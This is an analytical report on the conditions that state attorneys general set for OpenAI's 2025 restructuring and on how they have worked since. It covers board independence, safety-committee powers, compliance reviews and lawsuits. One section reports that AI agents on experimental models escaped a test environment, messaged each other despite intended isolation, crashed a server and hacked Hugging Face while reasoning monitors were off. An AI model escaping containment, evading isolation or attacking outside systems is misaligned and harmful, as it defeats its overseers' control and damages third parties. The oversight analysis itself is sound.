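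This resemblance is modest evidence for the campaign's influence, because the limits on what OpenAI would accept are another good explanation. OpenAI's directors could agree to keep the control they already had over the company, but they were never likely to agree to dissolve their own nonprofit or hand over its assets. Bonta and Jennings would probably have had to sue to force either outcome, and they might have lost. If they wanted a settlement, they would have ended up closer to the campaign's position even if they had found the coalition more persuasive.

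The more demanding groups may also have helped the campaign by making its request seem moderate. OpenAI may have found it easier to agree to keep the nonprofit in charge when others were asking to abolish it. In that case, the other groups would have added to the pressure, but the outcome would have followed the campaign's version of the remedy.

### The Legislature and the ballot

Besides Bonta and Jennings, California legislators could also have stopped the conversion. On 24 March 2025, Assemblymember Diane Papan filed a bill, AB 501, that did not mention OpenAI but would have applied to it. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five years. It would have barred them from becoming business corporations or selling assets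 worth more than $100 million.

The proposal lasted ten days. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that on 3 April Papan replaced the entire text, unannounced, with provisions about liens on aircraft. The Assembly gave the bill final approval in August 2026 by 78 votes to 0, but by then it dealt with "lawsuits, liens, and other encumbrances", according to LegiScan's *CA AB501*.

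The bill had stopped being a threat a month before the May decision, so it cannot explain much of that decision. The bill's failure probably made the attorneys general more important to OpenAI's critics. The coalition filed its petition six days after Papan's amendment.

Campaigners later proposed a California ballot initiative on charitable assets. It would create a board of experts to oversee whether organizations kept to their charitable missions, require nonprofits that control companies to have genuinely independent directors, and give conversion agreements with the attorney general the force of law. These proposals came too late to have influenced the May decision, and they are closer to Public Citizen's and the coalition's concerns about independence than to anything Bonta obtained.

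### Partnership offers and subpoenas

OpenAI took the coalition's opposition seriously. Its lawyers replied at length to the petition within 36 days, and its representatives proposed a partnership. OpenAI is not known to have sent either attorney general a comparable reply to the former employees' April letter. This difference may reflect the form of the documents more than the strength of their arguments, since a formal petition called for a response.

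OpenAI had also recruited people the coalition's members would know. Robert Ross, an adviser on its nonprofit commission, had run The California Endowment, a health foundation whose current head, Brenda Solorzano, had signed the petition. OpenAI told Bonta that the commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, had been a senior vice president at the Endowment. OpenAI seems to have understood that California's foundations mattered to Bonta.

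OpenAI's approach was much less friendly by the summer. In early August 2025 it served separate subpoenas on Encode AI and Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in those months. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists the San Francisco Foundation, LASST and the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, among them. The recipients called the demands overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

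OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the Musk case. According to The Decoder, he argued that Encode had made itself part of that case by siding with Musk early on, and said OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that sending a sheriff to deliver a subpoena is standard procedure.

The explanation is reasonable for some of the questions. Encode had filed a brief in the case, and the coalition had used Musk's bid as its minimum price. OpenAI also suspected that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was backing its critics, according to Gizmodo. Meta had lobbied against the conversion, urging Bonta in December 2024 to stop it, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported. But Meta's letter to Bonta is not evidence that it paid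 others to write to him, and Calvin said he had no documents of the kind OpenAI wanted.

Kwon's reason is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI demanded so much from The Midas Project, which had helped organize the August open letter. According to The Decoder, OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, later said OpenAI had also asked about every former employee the group had spoken to and what they had discussed.

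Johnston's account is the best evidence from the subpoenas that OpenAI was especially interested in former employees. But that interest could simply reflect its trial preparation, since twelve of them had tried to file a brief in Musk's case. The known recipients were mostly organizations, including two whose lawyers helped write the April letter. OpenAI evidently took organized critics seriously and wanted to know whether a rival was behind them. It served the subpoenas after the May decision, so they are weak evidence of why the board changed its plan.

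### Blue Cross of California

Public Citizen and the coalition based their requests on what happened to California's nonprofit health insurers. In January 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. The attorney general's office, advocacy groups and the Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, pressed it to compensate the public. Blue Cross eventually agreed to fund two independent foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with more than $3 billion in stock and cash ($3.2 billion, according to Weissman).

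The heads of The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, which began with money from the insurer Health Net's conversion, signed the coalition's petition. They had good reason to know how well such settlements could work, but also a reason to view them favorably. According to the coalition, similar conversions nationwide had created, by a 1997 estimate, more than 60 foundations with about $10 billion in initial assets. The OpenAI nonprofit's stake was worth thirteen times that in October 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

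OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in May 2025 that the comparison "misses the mark". They said that OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting, and that the earlier cases relied on statutes that apply only to health facilities. The second argument is weaker in the case of Blue Cross, which moved its business to WellPoint three years before the Legislature passed the 1996 bill that the coalition identifies as the source of the law the lawyers cited. The coalition says the bill was a response to conversions like Blue Cross's. But the lawyers were right that the health cases were different, because Blue Cross had to satisfy a regulator that oversaw its whole industry and OpenAI did not.

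Public Citizen and the coalition did not mention a campaign by former employees in the accounts of the Blue Cross case they gave Bonta. The case therefore suggests that California might require a full price, paid to independent charities, when the pressure comes from regulators and outside advocates. The coalition wanted almost exactly this from OpenAI but did not get it.

OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with shares and charitable work but no control, was closer to the Blue Cross model than the final deal was. An attorney general following the 1990s example could have accepted the plan after raising the price and insisting on an independent board. Bonta and Jennings instead kept control with the nonprofit and left its board largely in place. Usual practice therefore explains their attention to financial fairness better than their attention to control. Something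 else must have persuaded them that control mattered, perhaps the former employees' campaign or just OpenAI's founding documents.

### The sale of Hershey

The Hershey case, which the campaign cited in its April letter, supports the opposite conclusion. A charitable trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children held voting control of Hershey Foods, the Pennsylvania chocolate company. In 2002 the trustees looked for a buyer to make the trust less dependent on one company. Former Hershey executives and alumni of the school campaigned against the sale alongside residents and the company's union. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the sale. The court temporarily blocked it, and the trustees abandoned the sale.

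At first sight, the Blue Cross and Hershey cases fit the theory that former insiders affect the outcome. Hershey's critics included former insiders, and the charity kept control, as it did at OpenAI. In the Blue Cross case, the critics seem to have been mainly outsiders, and the state got money.

But the former insiders at Hershey had powerful allies. The town feared losing its main employer, and Fisher was running for governor that year, so he would have had strong reasons to oppose the sale even if every former executive had supported it. The state also argued mainly that the sale would harm the community, not that the school needed a chocolate company to pursue its mission. The school could have spent the proceeds on the same purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit could not so easily buy another way to influence how AGI turns out, so the case for keeping control was arguably stronger at OpenAI than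 at Hershey.

The ruling was only a temporary order, and the sale collapsed before a full trial. The Hershey case still shows that an attorney general may defend a charity's control of a company even when buyers offer a high price. The former employees are therefore less needed to explain why Bonta and Jennings did the same.

### Which of OpenAI's conditions are unusual

These two cases are a very small sample, chosen by people who wanted to support an argument. They also differ in state law, the charity's purpose and what the public stood to lose. Many ordinary charity disputes end in private talks that go unreported. The comparison therefore cannot reliably show what the attorneys general would have done without the former employees, but it helps separate common terms from unusual ones.

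Blue Cross is a precedent for requiring the deal to be financially fair to the nonprofit, and Hershey is a precedent for keeping control with the charity. Neither case has an equivalent of the mission-only rule or of a charity's committee that can halt a product's release. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, told CalMatters that it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a public benefit corporation, and that the safety committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

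The terms specific to AI are better evidence of outside influence than those familiar from earlier charity disputes, because a state lawyer is less likely to have thought of them alone. But they are unusual mainly because OpenAI was unusual. It already had the committee, and its operating agreement already put the mission before profit. The absence of such terms from the earlier disputes therefore doesn't show that former employees supplied them.

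### The coalitions' verdict

The groups that wanted independent charities were the least satisfied with the result. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest" because the same people could sit on both boards. She also worried that startups would copy OpenAI to avoid taxes. Aguilar said nothing meaningful had changed, because the for-profit still influenced the nonprofit that was supposed to oversee it.

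Public Citizen had already dismissed the May decision as a commitment to the status quo. In October, its *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* again called on both attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit. Weissman predicted that the nonprofit would behave like a corporate foundation, doing some good work while serving the company's interests. He also thought the arrangement would protect OpenAI's managers from everyone else. Ordinary shareholders could not overrule the nonprofit, and he expected it to always side with management.

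Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever held the company to its values. That is too strong for the whole history, since the board fired Altman in 2023, but the episode mostly supports his point because the directors could not make their decision last. His prediction is less certain, because the October terms kept the safety committee's chair off the PBC's board, and outsiders would not necessarily hear about a release that the committee had quietly delayed.

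Some former employees shared the coalitions' main worry. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI and signed the April letter, told CalMatters that the safety committee needed more independence to work well. By January 2026, nonprofits and foundations outside the campaign were also questioning the OpenAI Foundation's independence and accountability, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

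Not For Private Gain, by contrast, called the October terms a substantial improvement on the original plan. This warmer reaction fits the fact that it had got more of what it wanted than Public Citizen or EyesOnOpenAI had. Its requests may have been met because the officials listened to it, or because they were the ones OpenAI was most willing to grant.

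## How the conditions have worked since October 2025

The former employees' campaign considered the mission-only rule the most important condition. The safety committee's right to approve the PBC's actions lets the nonprofit oversee the decisions the rule covers. It is hard to tell whether that right has changed anything at OpenAI, because the committee works in private and OpenAI has published neither the contract behind the right nor a record of its use. The public evidence comes mostly from Musk's trial, a serious security failure in July 2026 and the investigations that followed.

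### Two requests for delay

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified at the trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026). He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

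Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee has real power, although it also helped OpenAI, which was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

The main uncertainty is when the committee made the two requests. It has been able to delay launches since September 2024, so it may have made one or both before the attorneys general imposed any conditions. If the requests were equally likely to fall on any day between September 2024 and Kolter's testimony, the chance that both came before the recapitalization would be about 46 percent. It is also unclear why managers didn't push back. They may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for short delays that caused them little trouble.

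### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

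The weeks before the attack are more informative about oversight than the attack itself. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that check the models' written reasoning for trouble were not running on these tests.

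So people at OpenAI decided at least twice to carry on. There is no public evidence that the committee heard about either decision. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that role began after the damage had occurred. By early September Kolter had made no public comment on this or other recent incidents, according to a TechCrunch report that the Ukrainian news site Internetua published in translation.

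It seems more likely that the committee did not know about the warning signs than that it knew and accepted the risk. Not For Private Gain reports that one OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May but did not understand what they meant. If the people closest to the tests missed the messages' significance, a few part-time directors had little chance of spotting it.

### Whether a power over releases reaches internal tests

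The committee's best-known power, halting a release, could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was testing these models and not releasing them. But its formal authority goes beyond releases. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives it oversight of safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and testing a model is part of developing it. The committee can require measures "up to and including" halting a release, which should cover a smaller step such as pausing a test.

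The argument against this reading is that the approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If the committee had previously reviewed models only when they were nearly ready for launch, OpenAI could argue that the approval right applies only at that stage. Everything Kolter described at the trial fits that narrower practice. The contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, which OpenAI had to give to Bonta, might settle the question, but the public cannot read it.

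The broader reading seems better, so the committee could probably have stopped the tests if it had known about them. But in practice, an approval right depends on somebody asking for approval. Somebody is more likely to ask before a product launch, which has a date and many people waiting for it, than before an internal test, which an engineer may restart without ever thinking of the nonprofit's directors.

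OpenAI's published rules would not have helped that engineer much. The Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough, covers models in internal use. But OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law, but it deals mainly with models outside the company.

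Not For Private Gain cites the attack as a reason to rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. The rule's wording gives that rating little support. The rule limits what directors and committee members may consider but does not guarantee good decisions, and there is no evidence that any director took part in the decisions of late June and early July.

In May 2025 the campaign had asked for a duty that bound the company's officers as well as its directors. It did not get this, which had a practical effect here. Such a duty would have covered the executives responsible for testing, and might have given the attorneys general a clearer claim after the attack. It would have been less likely to prevent the attack, since the staff seem to have misjudged the danger rather than weighed it against profit.

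### Part-time directors and the people they depend on

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and the appointments it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety". The campaign took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. That reading is a little harsh, since the question was about research, but Taylor's description is odd for an organization whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

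A committee without its own staff has to rely on what employees tell it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other advisory bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

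OpenAI says it fired the employees for mishandling sensitive information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). According to the letter, they did not leak a story to the press and followed the company's norms at the time. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious about raising concerns, and the committee has few other ways to learn of a problem.

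### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. On 18 August it promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and said it would slow model training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later.

By early September OpenAI had released Astra, a model it designated as having critical cyber capabilities. Internetua's article says the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards before any model reached the critical level, but OpenAI was still working on them when Not For Private Gain wrote its report. The committee may therefore have had to judge Astra without a settled standard.

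On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three fired researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back away from this promise, and especially from its work with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI did not back away, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside groups that would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems on site.

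These assessors may do more to expose problems than anything in the 2025 conditions, but the conditions don't require them. OpenAI describes the arrangement as a pilot, so whether it continues depends largely on the company's goodwill.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Nonprofit control did not visibly make OpenAI's testing safer than Anthropic's or Meta's. This partly supports Lévesque's (2026) argument in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies end up putting financial interests first whatever their legal structure. The argument does not hold for every decision, however, because OpenAI accepted some delay when the committee asked for it and again after the attack.

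### Checking the conditions

Two groups of critics have published assessments of OpenAI's compliance. Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty commitments in September 2026. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", which mostly means it had no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially noncompliant, one as partially compliant and one as uncertain, and said it was too early to judge the other two. The report's five signatories came from LASST and Encode AI and did not include Page Hedley.

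EyesOnOpenAI told Bonta in a May 2026 letter that the board structure "does not have sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". It published its *OpenAI Report Card* in October. Both groups had opposed OpenAI's original plan and wanted the attorneys general to stay involved, so their verdicts need checking against the official texts.

| Condition | Not For Private Gain's verdict | Check against the official texts and later events |
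|---|---|---|
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter described two formal requests for delay, without public dates |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| Mission-only rule | Potentially noncompliant | The rule binds directors and committee members, and none is known to have decided on the tests |
| The PBC supplies staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | The PBC owes only what the nonprofit reasonably requires |
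| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | The PBC's own board decides who counts as independent |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Too early to judge | Probably met in September 2026 |
| The PBC reports publicly on its mission every year | Too early to judge | No report seems to have appeared |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers | Partially compliant | The memorandum only requires OpenAI to "continue" its measures |
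| OpenAI's leaders meet Bonta's office regularly | Presumed compliant | Bonta later accused OpenAI of withholding information |
| The PBC publishes the Charter | Compliant | The Charter is online and still includes the promise to stop competing and assist |

The annual report should have been the easiest condition to verify. The memorandum calls for public reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first one. On the natural reading, OpenAI owed the first report by about 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. The company could argue that it can only report on the first year after that year has ended, but this argument gets weaker each month.

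The Charter condition is the one most likely to have come from the campaign, but it has had no visible effect. OpenAI has left the text on its website and has said little about how it would decide to stop competing with another company, and the memorandum does not require it to say more.

The critics object to the independence standard as much as to OpenAI's compliance with it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards in July 2026, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. According to the report card, OpenAI also signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares, about two months after the memorandum. These are good reasons to doubt the directors' independence, but they don't prove a breach, because the PBC's board itself judges whether directors are independent.

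### Whether Paul Christiano is a "current" director

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises a US government center that tests AI models, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI.

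Christiano's appointment came 49 days before OpenAI's deadline for having a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The report card concludes that he met the requirement, though only just. That is correct for Delaware, where the Department of Justice's summary requires "at least two directors", including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that minimum.

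California's memorandum is less clear. It says that within a year "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the directors who sat on both boards should have left the PBC's board. If it means a director at the deadline, he qualifies.

The word adds more under the first reading, since anyone who serves on a board is already a current director. But the second reading fits Delaware's version, and the two offices negotiated nearly identical terms. It also serves the apparent purpose of having another director without a duty to the PBC's stockholders. A court would probably accept Christiano, and Bonta has not publicly objected to him.

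After Christiano's appointment, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. Moving an existing director off the PBC's board as well would have reduced the overlap to eight.

With Christiano, the committee also has a former employee who is openly worried about OpenAI's work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

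Christiano's appointment is little evidence of the earlier campaign's influence. He had not signed the April 2025 letter, and the nonprofit chose him soon after the Hugging Face attack, when it had an obvious reason to want a respected safety researcher. But the 2025 condition may have affected which boards he sits on. Without it, OpenAI could have given him a seat on both, as it did with Vélez and Vince.

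### Two doubtful claims in the report card

The report card says the memorandum requires the nonprofit to "properly staff and resource" the Safety and Security Committee, but no clause requires this. The clause on staff and resources requires the PBC to provide them to the nonprofit as a whole and does not mention the committee.

The nonprofit's board also has the final say on what the nonprofit reasonably needs, so if the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the board hasn't insisted on any. That may be poor oversight by the directors, who owe a duty of care under charity law, but it would not by itself put the PBC in breach. The PBC would be in breach if it had refused the nonprofit's request for reasonable help, and nobody has reported such a refusal.

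The report card also says OpenAI dropped safety from the nonprofit's mission in the restructuring, but the official texts don't support that as a claim about the nonprofit's legal mission. The memorandum keeps the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and the Delaware Department of Justice described that mission in October 2025 as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since.

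The report card's more detailed note makes the narrower claim that OpenAI removed "safety" from its "mission-statement language". That can be true, because a company can shorten its description of its mission without amending the legal document. Critics can fairly call the change a sign of OpenAI's priorities, but it did not release the directors from any duty.

The report card says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but OpenAI disbanded the first team it lists, Superalignment, in 2024, before the restructuring. No condition required OpenAI to keep any particular team.

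### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena is a legal demand for information and does not have to accuse anyone of a breach. On 2 November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Jennings's office had also served an investigative subpoena. It is unclear whether her office was relying on the 2025 conditions, its general authority over charities or some other law.

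The California Attorney General sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the PBC as defendants. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models without proper supervision when it knew they were dangerous.

The caption cites two general laws, not the memorandum. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta could have brought such claims against an AI company that had never been a charity. Section 17200 also allows a plaintiff to rely on violations of other laws, so the case could still involve OpenAI's duties as a charity.

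General law had practical advantages for Bonta over the memorandum, which sets no penalties. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would have to show what directors had considered in private, whereas to prove that OpenAI misled the public, he can compare its public assurances with what happened. The Federal Trade Commission, which had no part in the 2025 conditions, sent OpenAI its own demands for documents in October, according to the report card. Officials would probably have investigated the attack even without the conditions.

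The complaint also raises doubts about whether the conditions kept Bonta informed. Besides regular meetings, the memorandum requires OpenAI to give his office "timely information about its operations". But Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta doesn't suggest in the complaint that he learned this through the meetings.

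### A warning from "current and former employees"

Paragraph 9 of the complaint cites "current and former employees of OpenAI" as warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Bonta's lawyers may also have listened to former employees in 2025, since they now quote them in court.

The warning appears word for word in Christiano's statement of 9 September, ten weeks before the lawsuit. Christiano was a former employee, but he was writing as a new director of the nonprofit, one of the two defendants. Current employees may have repeated his sentence elsewhere, which would explain why the complaint attributes it to more than one person. If they did not, the complaint presents one director's opinion as the testimony of a group.

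Either way, the quotation is weak evidence about 2025. A lawyer suing a company over dangerous tests has good reason to quote an insider who says the danger is real, whether or not the office has taken advice from insiders. To use invented numbers, if the chance of such a quotation was 60 percent with influence from former employees on Bonta's office in 2025 and 50 percent without it, finding the quotation would multiply the odds of influence by only 1.2.

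The subject and the people were also different. Christiano was warning about the technical risk of losing control of AI, while the April 2025 letter was about who should control a charity. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for Bonta's office, is not among the lawyers named on the complaint. By November 2026 the office could also cite an actual attack, so lawyers who had found former employees' warnings speculative in 2025 would have had good reason to quote one.
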